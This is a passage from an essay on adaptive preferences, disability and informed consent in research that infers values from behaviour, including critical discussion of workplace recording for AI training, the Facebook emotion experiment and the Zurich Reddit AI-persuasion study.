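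Nussbaum (2003), in *Capabilities as Fundamental Entitlements*, defends a list of ten central capabilities, including bodily integrity. These are things people must really be able to do or be to live with dignity. She bases the list on an idea of truly human functioning, and so partly on a view of human nature. In her view, a society that leaves any citizen below some threshold on any of the ten is not fully just, however satisfied that citizen is.

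Nussbaum's list requires that people have certain options, not that they use them, so an observer interpreting their behaviour should consider which options they had. If a woman never tries to visit a clinic she cannot get to, that is no argument against building one nearby, but her choice deserves more respect if she stays away from a clinic next door. Nussbaum applies the same reasoning to Jayamma, who worked at a brick kiln that paid women less than men for heavier work. Jayamma didn't protest, because she took this to be how things were and always would be, and Nussbaum doesn't think her silence justifies the wages.

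Nussbaum admits that her list of capabilities goes against what many women have wanted for themselves. She replies that it largely matches what people want when they are informed and unafraid, and that people's desires should still have some role in justifying it. But if a woman's preferences conflict with the list, someone has to decide whether she is uninformed or simply disagrees. Terlazzo (2014), in *The Perfectionism of Nussbaum's Adaptive Preferences*, objects that Nussbaum relies on the concept of adaptive preferences without giving a clear account of it. An observer therefore has no firm rule for when to correct a preference.

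### Bargaining rather than giving in

The philosopher Serene Khader thinks outsiders are too quick to call people's preferences adaptive. According to a review of her book *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, she defines a preference as adaptive if it is inconsistent with basic flourishing, the person formed it in conditions that hinder flourishing, and we believe she might give it up after examining it and experiencing better conditions. This definition doesn't imply that the person is irrational or incapable of running her own life.

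Khader describes three mistakes that outsiders make. They may treat a choice as a settled preference when the person is only making the best of a bad situation. They may also overlook a trade-off that circumstances force on the person. Khader's example is a woman who risks HIV infection rather than anger her husband by refusing unprotected sex. She still cares about her health, but she could lose her income and physical safety by refusing. Finally, outsiders may mistake an unfamiliar way of living well for deprivation. *Sen and the Art of Motorcycle Maintenance* considers young people who had rejected higher education, a case where outsiders could easily make this mistake.

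Khader also argues that people in hardship rarely lose all desire for what is good for them. Vasanti fits this description. By Nussbaum's account, she wanted the violence to end and more control over her income throughout her marriage, but she didn't yet think of the abuse as a violation of her rights. Nussbaum adds that oppressed women often say one thing in front of those with power over them and another to people they trust, and that their covert actions may also be revealing. An observer who records only public behaviour could easily mistake caution for acceptance.

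The reviewer asks why Khader calls a reasonable response to bad conditions an adaptive preference rather than simply a choice made under bad conditions. The distinction affects what a researcher should expect when conditions improve. A woman who was only making the best of things should change her behaviour fairly quickly, while one who has come to prefer her situation may not.

Khader proposes that outsiders begin with a deliberately vague idea of flourishing and work out the details in discussion with the people concerned. Bruckner's *In defense of adaptive preferences* (2009) argues that many adaptive preferences are fully rational, and it separates good ones from bad ones by how the person herself appraises them. Both proposals show more respect than overruling her from outside. But the people most used to hardship may approve of their own resignation, as Jayamma might have done, and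 neither proposal helps much with someone who can't take part in a discussion.

### Is contentment with disability adaptive?

Many disabled people say that their lives go well, and some philosophers discount this as adaptation. Barnes (2009), in *Disability and adaptive preference*, objects that this reasoning begs the question. A philosopher who calls a disabled woman's contentment a distortion must already assume that her disability is bad for her, which is the question her contentment was supposed to help answer. In later work, including her *Reply to Guy Kahane and Julian Savulescu*, Barnes defends what she calls the mere-difference view, on which being disabled makes a person different but not automatically worse off. In another 2009 article, she had already compared disabled people to other minorities and denied that her position would make it permissible to cause disability or to withhold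 treatment for it.

Barnes's argument shows that we can't discount people's contentment merely because they are disabled, but not that their contentment is a reliable guide to how well their lives are going, because Sen's exploited worker is content too. Nearly everyone agrees that exhaustion and untreated illness are bad for the worker. But people disagree about whether disability is bad for disabled people, so we need other evidence to settle that.

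In *The disability paradox*, Albrecht and Devlieger (1999) report semi-structured interviews with 153 people with disabilities. Of those with moderate to serious disabilities, 54.3% rated their quality of life as good or excellent, although most outsiders would expect such lives to be undesirable. This is strong evidence against the idea that a serious disability always makes people unhappy with their lives. But almost half of these participants gave a lower rating, and the figure can't show what difference disability makes unless we know how similar people without disabilities would answer.

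Albrecht and Devlieger also looked for an explanation in what people told them. Quality of life depended on a balance between body, mind and spirit and on harmonious relationships, both for participants who rated theirs as good and for those who rated it as poor. If so, a disabled person with close friends may be better off than a lonely person without a disability. But people might achieve such a balance partly by expecting less, so this explanation doesn't rule out adaptation.

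A disability can change the options a person has. *The Disability Paradox* is based on interviews with 13 educated disabled women in Ethiopia. They described severe hardships, but also opportunities that came with being disabled, including in education. Some of their satisfaction may therefore reflect real advantages. But the study included only women who had achieved a great deal, so it can't show how common such opportunities are.

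### Patients and the public

People without a disability often expect life with one to be much worse than disabled people say it is. Gill (1999), in *Facts About Disability and 'Quality of Life'*, cites a 1994 study by Gerhart and colleagues in which 86% of people paralysed by injuries high in the spinal cord rated their quality of life as average or better. Only 17% of emergency doctors, nurses and technicians thought their own would be average or better if they were paralysed in this way.

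The staff may have been wrong because they mostly saw patients soon after an injury, or because people imagining paralysis think about what they would lose and forget what would stay the same. The patients may have learned new skills and found new things to enjoy. They may also have lowered their standards, or compared themselves with other patients when they called their lives "average". The people who coped worst may have died or declined to take part. Of these explanations, only lowered standards are the kind of adaptation that worries Sen.

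Another comparison in Gill's list found no differences between 190 physically disabled people and 195 others in life satisfaction, frustration or mood. Mood probably depends less on a person's standards than their judgement of life as a whole does, so this result is some evidence against the idea that disabled people are only using the words differently. But a study of this size would miss a true difference of a fifth of a standard deviation about half the time. Gill also helped compile the list for Not Dead Yet, a campaign group with reason to choose favourable results. Researchers can ask people who have recovered from a condition to compare life with and without it, but those people have to rely on memory and may have come to see the condition as an outsider would.

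The gap matters when health services assign a number to how good life is in a particular state of health. One method is to ask people how many years in full health would be as good as ten years in that state. Someone who says eight gives the state a value of 0.8. Suppose patients value life with paralysis at 0.8 and the public values it at 0.6. The table shows how many years of full health two treatments would then be worth.

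| Treatment | Patients' values | Public's values |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps a paralysed person alive for ten more years | 8 | 6 |
| Cures a person's paralysis for ten years | 2 | 4 |

Using the patients' values strengthens the case for saving disabled people's lives but weakens the case for spending money on curing or preventing their disabilities, so neither set of values favours disabled people in every decision.

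In *Disability, rationality, and justice*, the philosopher Jessica Begon argues that a preference can be a poor guide to what society owes someone without being irrational or a poor guide to that person's own interests. She calls preferences that are unreliable in the first way "justice" adaptive preferences, and those that are a poor guide to the person's interests "well-being" adaptive preferences. For example, a wheelchair user may be content to stay away from a library that has only stairs. We can believe her when she says that her life is going well and still think that the library owes her a ramp.

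### Three rules for the observer

Vasanti eventually left her husband. Nussbaum (2012) reports that she later got a loan of her own through SEWA, an Indian organisation of self-employed women, and used it to repay her brothers. She could also enrol in SEWA's literacy classes. By then she was helping other women report violence to the police. A researcher who had observed her from the beginning could have followed one of three rules.

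The simplest rule is to take her behaviour at face value. During the marriage, the researcher would have recorded that she preferred to stay. This rule treats her as the best judge of her own risks, and an outsider who had removed her from the marriage without giving her an income might well have made her life worse. But the rule confuses what she preferred with what she could get. The researcher's results would suggest to any policymakers who used them that women like her have little need for refuges or loans.

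Another rule is to use an outside standard, such as Nussbaum's list, to correct what the researcher infers from her behaviour. The researcher would then have counted the abuse as bad for her from the first day, whatever she did or said. The rule is quick, and in this case it gives the right answer. But the list can't show how she weighed her safety against having children or a home, so it is a poor guide to what would have helped her most. The rule also depends on a normative assumption that her behaviour can't correct. If the standard is wrong about some other group, as Barnes thinks the usual view of disability is, the researcher will keep dismissing the evidence against it.

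The third rule is to observe her again after her options improve. By the time Vasanti had left and had her own money, she had experienced both lives, and her work with other women suggests that she didn't regret leaving. This is much better evidence than her behaviour during the marriage, but it doesn't show which change mattered. Nussbaum says Vasanti viewed the abuse differently before her husband's vasectomy, when she thought she might still have children, so money may not have been the main reason she left.

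People may also change what they ask for before their circumstances improve much. Nussbaum talked to severely malnourished women in a dry part of Andhra Pradesh, whose village had no reliable clean water. Before a government programme to raise awareness of health and living conditions, they apparently felt no anger about this and didn't think of themselves as malnourished. Afterwards they demanded clean water, electricity and a health visitor, kept flies off their food and washed more often. They were happy with the improvements and wouldn't have gone back to living as they had before. Nussbaum describes only women who had been through the programme, so we can't be sure how much of the change it caused. But a researcher who relied on their earlier behaviour would have found almost no demand for clean water.

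Improving people's options doesn't always change what they choose. *When Microcredit Doesn't Empower Poor Women* discusses poor women who still preferred a subordinate position after receiving small loans. They may really have preferred it, or their options may have improved less than they seemed to. Crooked Timber's *Some Thoughts About Women's Empowerment* (2018) notes that when women earn more, men often spend more on themselves and contribute less to the household, such as by leaving women to pay the children's school fees. The women's bargaining position then stays the same. According to the review of Khader's book, a woman's earnings can even expose her to more violence at home. A researcher therefore has to check both whether a woman has received money and whether she can keep and use it.

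Observing people again has other drawbacks. It can take years, and many people's options never improve. The researcher also needs a standard for what counts as an improvement. And people adapt to good conditions as well as bad ones. Nussbaum cites studies in which people valued the same object more highly once they owned it, so circumstances shape the later preferences too. The main reason to trust them more is that the person has now tried both ways of living.

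It therefore makes sense to use the outside standard to decide which options to open up, and the person's later behaviour to learn which of them she wants. If a woman has a secure income and a safe place to go, has had time to get used to them, and still stays with her husband, there is much less reason to discount her choice. If disabled people have accessible homes and transport and are still content to be disabled, their contentment is harder to explain as resignation. Researchers who can't improve anyone's options can at least record what those options were, so that anyone who later observes the same people will know what has changed.

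## What does a participant have to agree to?

A researcher recording Vasanti's options would have had to write down that her husband abused her and that she depended on him. She might well have wanted a say in who read those notes. Researchers usually give people that say by asking for informed consent, which is voluntary agreement by someone who understands what the researchers will do and can refuse or withdraw.

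Consent is harder than usual in research on values. Participants agree to be recorded, but researchers use the recording to draw conclusions about their values, which participants may find surprising or wrong. Often nobody has yet decided how those conclusions will be used.

### Agreeing to a recording and agreeing to an inference

Informed consent requires adequate information, an understanding of it, the mental capacity to decide, freedom from pressure and a real chance to stop. All five conditions are hard to meet when a researcher asks the care-home resident for permission to film her at supper.

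The researcher can accurately describe the camera to a participant but can't yet say what the study will find. The film might show that she avoids the table where people say grace, and someone might conclude that she has lost her faith. To understand what she is agreeing to, she would have to know that a model can infer something revealing about her from many ordinary facts. She may feel unable to refuse if the people who want the film also bring her meals. It is also easier to remove the camera than to remove the influence of her footage from a model trained on it.

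A consent form could allow participants to agree separately to being recorded, to having certain kinds of conclusions drawn about them, and to having those conclusions used for certain purposes. A resident could then let her home learn what she likes to eat but forbid guesses about her religion.

She may also dispute one of the model's conclusions. Suppose it implies that she would rather not eat with her sister, who lives in the same home, and she denies it. She may be right, or she may be embarrassed, and the researcher has no neutral way to tell which, since her behaviour fits more than one set of wants. But she shouldn't have to prove the conclusion false before the home stops using it, because it could cause a quarrel whether or not it is true. Sorensen and colleagues' suggestion that people edit their own value profiles would let her delete it. Some people would rather not see such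 a profile, so the researcher should also ask participants whether they want to.

Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt argued in 2019 that European data-protection law gives people much less control over what others infer about them than over the data they provide. They proposed a "right to reasonable inferences", under which an organisation would have to justify a damaging inference before acting on it.

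### Rules for researchers

The World Medical Association's *Declaration of Helsinki* (2024) sets out ethical principles for medical research on people, including research on identifiable data. It requires researchers to explain their aims, methods, funding, conflicts of interest and the risks in plain language, and to tell participants that they may refuse or withdraw without reprisal. Researchers also need consent for any foreseeable later use of identifiable data. If getting consent is impracticable, they may study stored data only with an ethics committee's approval. The Declaration isn't a law, and an economist studying shoppers or a company training robots falls outside its scope.

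The main American regulation is the Common Rule, whose current text is HHS's *Amended Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018). It applies to research that federal departments conduct or support, so it usually doesn't cover research that a company pays for itself.

The Common Rule treats public behaviour leniently. The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS, 1981) exempted several kinds of research, including the observation of public behaviour, on the ground that they "normally present little or no risk of harm to subjects". Under the pre-2018 Code of Federal Regulations, the exemption did not apply if researchers recorded who people were and disclosure could harm them, for example by making them lose their jobs. The current version exempts such observation if researchers don't record identities in a readily recognisable form, if disclosure would not cause such harm, or if an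 ethics board has checked the privacy safeguards.

The regulation doesn't define public behaviour, but its definition of private information includes behaviour in a setting where people can reasonably expect that nobody is observing or recording them. The exemption plainly covers a researcher who counts strangers at café tables, but probably not one who films named residents in their own dining room for 200 evenings.

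The test of harm also covers what would happen if the recorded information got out. Hardly anyone would be embarrassed if others learned where they sat at supper, but more people might be embarrassed by what a model had concluded from it.

### European rules on data and emotions

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and withdrawing it must be as easy as giving it. But consent is only one of several legal grounds for using personal data. An organisation can sometimes use people's data lawfully without their agreement by relying on its own legitimate interests instead.

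The GDPR has stricter rules for sensitive data, such as data on health, ethnicity, political opinions, sexual orientation and religious or philosophical beliefs. To use such data, an organisation needs the person's explicit consent or another special justification, such as research with suitable safeguards. A record of someone's values could easily count as sensitive. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that information is sensitive even if it reveals a sensitive fact only indirectly. In that case, the name of an official's partner could reveal his sexual orientation. Film of a resident avoiding the table where people say grace could be sensitive for the same reason.

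The EU's AI Act bans the use of AI to infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban covers inferences from biometric data, such as a face, a voice or a way of typing. It doesn't cover pain, which the Act treats as a physical state. A care home could therefore use an app to detect pain in a resident's face, but it could not use the same app to infer whether her carer was happy at work.

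The AI Act's ban on inferring emotions does not cover values, so an employer who concluded from computer records that a worker cared more about her family than her career would not break it, though the GDPR would still apply. A separate clause in the Act bans systems that sort individuals by their biometric data to infer political opinions or philosophical beliefs, and it could apply to some attempts to infer values from faces.

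### People who cannot give consent

A person can have the capacity to make one decision and lack it for another. In England and Wales, capacity under the Mental Capacity Act depends on whether the person can understand the relevant information, remember it long enough to decide, weigh it and communicate a decision. A resident with early dementia might be able to do this when a researcher asks to sit with her at supper, but not when the researcher explains that a company may later train a model on the notes. She could then consent to the observation but not to the use of the notes for training.

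If a participant can't consent, the Declaration of Helsinki requires consent from a legally authorised representative. Researchers must also seek the participant's assent, a sign of willingness, if she can give it, and should respect her dissent. The study must be likely to benefit her or involve only minimal risk and burden. American rules on research with children define assent as active agreement, so a child who merely fails to object has not assented.

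Researchers infer assent from behaviour, which is the same kind of inference they are studying. If a resident pushes the camera away, her meaning is fairly clear. If she ignores it, she may be content or may not know what it is. Several of the residents whom Lucock and colleagues tested politely deferred to the experimenter about food, and people like them could look willing to take part in almost anything. Researchers can reduce this risk by showing a resident the camera every evening and treating doubtful signs as a refusal. However, she still cannot object to what they infer from her behaviour, because she does not know they are inferring anything.

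Representatives make mistakes too. The proxies in the stroke study usually failed to predict when a patient would have joined a randomised trial, so they may keep out many people who would have liked to take part. Representatives may also have interests of their own. A manager who wants to show that residents are happy shouldn't give permission on their behalf, and a daughter may not want anyone to find out that her mother prefers the company of the staff.

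The Mental Capacity Act also restricts what the research can be about. It must concern the condition that impairs the person's capacity, or the treatment or care of people with that condition, and it must not be possible to do the research equally well using only people who can consent. A study of what people with dementia want from a care home would probably meet these requirements. A company that wanted to include a few people with dementia in a general dataset, so that the data represented everybody, might well not. Rules that protect people who cannot consent from exploitation can therefore also keep their values out of the results.

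### Everyone else in the picture

A camera in the dining room also records people who never agreed to take part. Suppose 11 other people eat there and each has a 90% chance of agreeing, independently of the rest. The chance that all of them agree is 0.9^11, or about 31%, not counting visitors.

Researchers can limit what they record about other people by filming one table, blurring faces or writing notes about a single person, but this may remove information the study needs. Company was one of the features in the resident's reward function, so a record of her preferences is partly a record of whom she sits with. If she always leaves when one man arrives, her data also include information about him.

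Filming at home raises the same problem on a much larger scale. *How filming your chores could train the android butlers of the future* (Yang, 2026) describes Micro1, a Californian company with about 4,000 contractors in 71 countries who record household chores with cameras strapped to their heads. They send in more than 160,000 hours of footage a month to help train robots. A contractor can agree to film her own hands, but she can't consent for a guest who walks into the kitchen. For young children, a parent's permission is the best anyone can get, and here the parent may be the paid contractor.

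### When the person asking pays the wages

In April 2026 Meta told its American employees that it would record their mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes on their work computers and take occasional screenshots. It wanted to train AI models to use computers the way people do. *Meta's Worker Surveillance Tests EU Rules on AI and Labor* (Carolan, 2026) reports that staff who asked whether they could opt out learned that they couldn't. Meta left out European staff because EU privacy law doesn't permit this kind of recording.

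Meta employees accept monitoring of their work devices when they join, as Biometric Update's *Meta tracks employee keystroke data for agentic AI model training* points out. But Entrepreneur's *Meta Moves Forward With Its Controversial Plan to Track Employees* contrasts the new recording of keystrokes for AI training with routine monitoring for security and compliance. Meta cut about 8,000 jobs in May, and employees who agreed to routine monitoring had not agreed to help build a product that might replace them.

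More than 1,800 employees eventually signed a petition against the programme. In June Meta let them pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time. Only certain groups could get full exemptions, such as remote workers with slow connections and people who handled sensitive material, according to People Matters' *Meta adds 30-minute pause option to employee tracking programme after backlash*. Then an engineer discovered that people across the company could access the recordings, which reportedly included private conversations. Meta switched the programme off within hours, according to NDTV's *Meta Was Collecting Employee Data To Train Its AI*. It was still suspended in September, when Mathur (2026) reported in *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* that participation would be optional if the programme returned.

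A manager had earlier assured staff that the data were "tightly controlled". Even an employee who was glad to help would have been relying on that promise when they agreed.

Even if such a programme is optional, people may not feel free to refuse, because they may worry about what their manager will think. TechTarget's *Meta's AI training with keystrokes* notes that under the GDPR, consent in this setting rarely counts as freely given. A European Commission spokesperson told Carolan that EU law also bans inferring employees' emotions. Carolan objects that neither the GDPR nor the AI Act deals with workers whose data help make their own jobs redundant.

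Factory workers in India have had even less say. NPR's *These workers help train robots who could one day steal their jobs* (2026) describes Shoba Kirubakaran, who packs aprons in Karur for $90 a month. Managers had told her to wear a camera three times, and she learned from the reporter that the footage was for training robots. Truthout's *Indian Workers Are Resisting Efforts to Train Their AI Robot Replacements* reports that personnel staff at another factory told tailors the cameras would show clients how good their work was. The tailors opened the cameras, played the memory cards on their phones and found that the cameras were also recording everything they said.

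The Guardian looked at six factories in five Indian states and interviewed seven technology firms. According to the summary in Dagens' *Cameras strapped to factory workers' heads*, none of the firms said it asked workers directly for consent, and several said the factory's management handled permission. The factories received money for the film, but the workers got nothing extra except an occasional soft drink. Some of the film also went into reports that ranked workers by productivity, so people who thought they were only demonstrating a skill could have been supplying evidence against themselves.

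Other people record themselves willingly. Jacobs's *Gig workers are getting paid to film their daily chores* quotes a man in Los Angeles who was happy to earn money for chores he had to do anyway. Recording there paid about $80 for two hours of usable video. In IBTimes UK's *'This Is a Dystopian Nightmare'*, an Indian garment worker says the extra income is important for supporting his family.

Participants who are paid can still give valid consent, but pay can make it expensive to refuse. Dar reports in *Why workers helping train AI robots are worried about losing their jobs* that some Indian workers earn between 250 and 350 rupees an hour for recording. That is several times what Kirubakaran makes, which is $90 a month for six nine-hour days a week, or about 40 cents an hour. Someone on her wage would have good reason to accept almost any terms, and, as with Vasanti's marriage, accepting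 them would show only that the alternative was worse. A fairer test is whether she could refuse and keep her ordinary job and pay.

European regulators may soon have to decide how much weight to give a contractor's agreement to being monitored. In October 2026 the privacy group noyb filed five complaints about Outlier, a platform where freelancers help to train AI systems. Its owner, Scale AI, replied that it discloses its monitoring and that contributors agree to it. Popular AI (2026) stresses in *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* that regulators have not found any wrongdoing.

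These companies mostly want to teach machines skills rather than values. But the same recordings show what people do when they are tired or interrupted, so a company could later use them to infer what its workers care about. Companies shouldn't treat permission to copy someone's hand movements as permission to infer their values.

### Two experiments without consent

For one week in January 2012, Facebook changed what 689,003 people saw from their friends. For one group, it hid some posts that contained positive words, and for another, some that contained negative words. The researchers, from Facebook and Cornell University, then counted such words in the users' own posts. People who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word per thousand and slightly more negative ones.

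The paper, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2014, claimed that users had given informed consent by accepting Facebook's data policy when they opened their accounts. Nobody had told them about the experiment or given them a way to opt out. Cornell's ethics board had not reviewed the design, on the grounds that Facebook had run the experiment for its own purposes. After a public outcry, the journal published an expression of concern about the lack of consent, but accepted that Facebook, as a private company, did not have to follow the Common Rule. The journal did not retract the paper, and Facebook announced a stricter internal review of its research.

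Between November 2024 and March 2025, University of Zurich researchers used AI to write more than 1,700 comments on Change My View, a Reddit forum where people post opinions and invite others to argue against them. The AI accounts posed as people, including a rape survivor and a Black man who opposed the Black Lives Matter movement. For some comments, the researchers used a language model to guess the other person's age, sex, ethnicity, location and politics from their past posts, so that the argument could be tailored to them. The researchers' instructions to the model falsely stated that these users had given informed consent.

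The university's ethics committee had advised the researchers to inform participants as far as possible and to respect the forum's rules, which forbade undisclosed AI comments. The advice wasn't binding, and the researchers did neither. They defended the study as important for understanding how AI might manipulate people, and said they had checked every comment before posting it. The moderators complained once they found out. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning, Reddit threatened legal action, and the researchers agreed not to publish.

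The guesses about users' politics would have needed consent even if no AI had posted anything, because users who chose to make individual opinions public had not agreed to have a profile built from them.

### Can researchers ever observe without asking?

The usual defence of observing people without consent is that the behaviour is public, the risk is low and asking is impracticable. The Common Rule exempts some public observation. It also lets an ethics board waive consent if the risk is minimal, the researchers could not practicably do the study otherwise, and the waiver won't harm participants' rights or welfare.

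The fact that behaviour is public is a good reason to let people watch it, but a weaker reason to let them store and combine records of it. Anyone in the street may see a man go into a clinic, but someone who films the street for a year and links his visits may learn about an illness he has told nobody about. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum argues that information carries the norms of the setting in which people shared it, so moving it elsewhere can violate privacy even if it was never secret. Members of Change My View expected other members to read their posts and argue with them, but did not expect a program to study them to find out how to persuade them.

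Low average risk can also hide serious harm to a few people. An effect of one word in a thousand is tiny, but Facebook didn't know which of its users were already depressed. If hiding cheerful posts badly upset only one person in 10,000, that would still be 30 people out of 300,000. The risk in research on values also tends to come after the observation, when somebody draws a conclusion and acts on it, so an ethics board that considers only the observation will miss it.

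Facebook could have shown the 689,003 people a message and enrolled those who said yes, without revealing the hypothesis. The Common Rule already exempts some harmless experiments that mislead adults, provided that they agree beforehand not to be fully informed. The players in the cooking game didn't know that the second cook was a program, but they had at least signed up for a study. Asking for consent does change who takes part, which is a real drawback, but it doesn't make asking impracticable.

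The legal scholar Michelle Meyer has offered a better defence of Facebook. She argues that the company was always free to show everyone fewer cheerful posts or fewer gloomy ones without asking, so it seems odd to object only when it tries both and measures the result. Her argument works well when the people affected would have accepted either option. It doesn't justify what the Zurich researchers did, because nobody had a right to post as an invented rape survivor.

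Observing people without their consent is defensible for something like counting how many people choose each table in a café, because the observer keeps no names, learns little about anyone and would disrupt the place by asking. The case for this gets weaker as researchers identify people, follow them for longer, enter their homes or interfere with what they see.

### Permission from a group

Individual consent doesn't protect people who took no part in a study but are described by its results. The Latino participants in Oliveira and colleagues' game agreed to play it. If a company used the resulting reward function to adjust its products for Latino customers in general, it would be relying on conclusions about millions of people who never gave consent.

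Some communities now ask for collective permission. The San of southern Africa are among the most heavily studied peoples in the world, and in 2017 San leaders in South Africa published the San Code of Research Ethics, in which they ask researchers for respect, honesty, justice and fairness, and care. Researchers must also follow a process that begins with submitting their plans to the San Council. One reason for the code was a 2010 genetic study. The researchers had consent from the individual men they sampled but had not consulted San leaders, who found some of the published material private and insulting.

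In 2019 the Global Indigenous Data Alliance published the CARE principles, which apply similar ideas to data. The principles are collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. Authority to control is the most demanding, because it gives Indigenous peoples a continuing say in how others use data about them, even after individuals have signed a consent form.

Collective permission requires someone with the authority to give it. The San have a council, but Latino Americans don't, and neither do the rail travellers whom an algorithm sorted into a cluster of people who care about comfort. Those travellers don't know they have been grouped. Leaders may also disagree with the people they speak for. Male elders who approve a study of family life may not ask the questions their wives would. Group permission therefore works best as a safeguard added to individual consent. Under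 the Declaration of Helsinki, too, researchers may consult community representatives but may not enrol anyone capable of consenting who hasn't freely agreed.

### Withdrawing after a model has been trained

If a participant withdraws before a model is trained, the researchers stop recording and delete what they have. After training, they can still delete the recordings and leave the person out of future versions, but the existing model keeps whatever it learned.

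How much that matters depends on the model. Suppose a hierarchical model of 50 residents takes its shared mean from the average of their estimates, which is 0.80, and the resident with an estimate of 2.23 withdraws. The new mean is

(50 × 0.80 − 2.23) / 49 = 0.77

Her withdrawal hardly affects the predictions for anybody else, and it may hardly affect the prediction for her. When the model compared her with other residents who had hearing aids, her estimate was 2.04. Without any of her own data it would be 2.0, the average for that group. For her withdrawal to be meaningful, she would have to be able to stop the home from applying the model to her, as well as from learning from her.

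Refitting a small statistical model takes seconds, but retraining a large language model is very expensive, so computer scientists have looked for other ways to remove one person's influence. One is to train separate parts of a model on different people's data. With 20 equal parts, removing a person means retraining only one part, which is about 5% of the work. Other methods adjust the finished model instead, but it is hard to verify that they have removed everything. Once people have downloaded a model, no one can recall every copy.

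Under the GDPR, withdrawing consent doesn't make earlier use of the data unlawful, and researchers can sometimes refuse to delete data if deletion would seriously damage their study. But Europe's data-protection authorities agreed in 2024 that a model trained on personal data isn't automatically anonymous, and that they could order the deletion of a model built on unlawfully used data. In 2021, the US Federal Trade Commission made the photo-storage company Everalbum delete facial-recognition models developed from customers' pictures, after accusing it of misleading those customers.

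People also need to know where their data went. NDTV reports that a manager at Meta denied in July that the company had used the employees' recordings to train its latest models, while a senior executive said the data had been more useful than expected. Meta has not explained how it used the recordings, so an employee who wanted to withdraw would not know what to ask for. An honest consent form would give the date after which data can no longer be removed from the model, and explain what deleting it would still achieve.

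### Asking once, broadly or repeatedly

Researchers can ask for consent to one study, to a range of future uses, or to each new use as it comes up. The last approach is called dynamic consent and usually relies on a website or app.

| Type of consent | What the person agrees to | What happens when someone proposes a new use |
|---|---|---|
| One-off | One described study | The researchers have to ask again |
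| Broad | Storage, and later research of described kinds | A board checks the safeguards, and the person may never hear of it |
| Dynamic | Whichever uses the person has approved so far | The person gets a message and can say yes or no |

One-off consent is the easiest kind to understand, but it suits research on values badly, because much of the value of a long behavioural record is in answering questions that nobody has thought of yet. Ten years later, researchers may be unable to find the participants to ask for consent again, or the participants may have died or lost the capacity to decide.

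Broad consent avoids this. The 2018 Common Rule allows it for identifiable information, as an alternative to consent for each study, according to COGR's *Summary of Changes to the Common Rule*. Later studies are exempt from full review if the researchers documented the consent and an ethics board carries out a limited check, under the conditions in UNC's *Final (Revised) Common Rule*. If someone refuses broad consent, the board cannot waive it afterwards, which gives the refusal some force. But a person who agrees to "research on well-being" can hardly foresee a model that predicts whether she is lonely. Broad consent is mostly trust in whoever will decide later, so its value depends largely on the board's independence.

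Dynamic consent suits uncertain uses best, because people decide about each use once they know what it is. A participant could allow research on mealtimes, refuse an advertiser and later change her mind about either. Dynamic consent also demands the most from participants, who have to keep reading messages and may start to approve requests without thinking if they get many. Researchers must also decide how to treat people who don't reply. Counting silence as refusal loses the data of people who are merely busy, but counting it as agreement is effectively broad consent.

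For the care-home resident, a mixture of these kinds of consent would work better than any one alone. She could give one-off consent to the recording, and broad consent to research that improves life in the home. The researchers would ask her permission again before drawing conclusions about her religion or health, or giving the data to a company. If she lost the capacity to consent, they would ask someone she had chosen beforehand. The staff would still put the camera away on any evening when she turned her back on it.

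## What does asking for consent do to the sample?

People who refuse to take part in a study may care more about privacy, or trust researchers less, than people who agree. Asking for consent may therefore exclude people partly because of the values researchers want to measure. Respecting a participant's wishes during the study can also leave gaps in the data. If staff put the camera away whenever a resident turns her back, the record leaves out the evenings when she wanted privacy.

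### A worked example

Suppose researchers ask 1,000 people for permission to record their meals. Half of them care strongly about privacy, and only 20% of that half agree. Of the other half, 80% agree. The sample then contains 100 people who care strongly about privacy and 400 who don't, so privacy-minded people fall from 50% of the population to 20% of the sample. Inviting 10,000 people would make the sample larger, but privacy-minded people would still make up 20% of it.

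Anything that goes along with a love of privacy shifts too. If 70% of the privacy-minded people and 30% of the others like to eat alone, the true figure for the population is 50%. The figure for the sample is

0.2 × 70% + 0.8 × 30% = 38%

Weighting by age hardly helps. Suppose half the population is under 50, and 40% of the younger people and 60% of the older ones prize privacy. The sample then contains 280 younger people, of whom 40 prize privacy, and 220 older people, of whom 60 do. Giving the two groups equal weight raises the estimated share of people who prize privacy from 20% to only 20.8%, because within each group those people were still much less likely to consent.

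Weighting participants by the attitude itself would work. If the researchers knew that half the population prized privacy, they could give each of the 100 privacy-minded participants a weight of 2.5 and everyone else a weight of 0.625, and the estimate for eating alone would return to 50%. But no census records how people feel about privacy, and a survey about it would tend to miss the same people. *Taste for Privacy* (2026), a study of which institutions American students would trust with personal information, acknowledges that the students who opted in may care less about privacy than those who didn't.

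Research on volunteering has found this problem. In the United States, some people who answer the Current Population Survey are later invited to take a survey about how they spend their time. *How Social Processes Distort Measurement* (Abraham, Helms and Presser, 2009) found that those who answered the later survey had reported much more volunteering in the earlier one than those who didn't. The same was true within demographic groups, so the usual weights could not correct the bias. *Enhancing the Understanding of the Relationship Between Social Integration and Nonresponse* (Amaya, 2015) added a measure of social ties to the weights, which usually reduced the bias, but only slightly.

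Abraham and colleagues found that the absence of the missing people generally didn't affect estimates of which characteristics go with volunteering. Researchers may therefore be able to identify who tends to hold a value even if they misjudge how common it is.

### Who lets researchers track them?

Agreeing to have one's behaviour recorded for months is a much bigger commitment than answering a questionnaire. For *Non-participation in smartphone data collection using research apps*, Keusch, Bähr and colleagues (2022) invited 4,293 members of a long-running German survey to install an app that would collect data from their phones for six months. Only 14.5% installed it, and 10.8% supplied every type of data at least once. Women, older people, less educated people and foreign citizens were less likely to take part.

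Everyone invited had already answered the survey, so the researchers could compare the people who installed the app with those who didn't. A study of the app's users alone would have overestimated how much people used social media and how many social contacts they had, and underestimated how many were out of work. Anyone who inferred values from the app's data might conclude that Germans care more about keeping in touch than they do.

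People agree more often to smaller requests. In a Dutch study that Keusch and colleagues describe, researchers asked people to share their location once. 67% said they would, and 69% of those did, which is 46% of everyone asked. But 93% of 152 men recently released from prison in Newark agreed to months of tracking. They received a smartphone to keep and free calls and data during the study. Keusch and colleagues suggest that parolees may also be more willing to comply with requests, in which case the high rate partly reflects how hard the men found it to refuse.

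### Evidence from medical records

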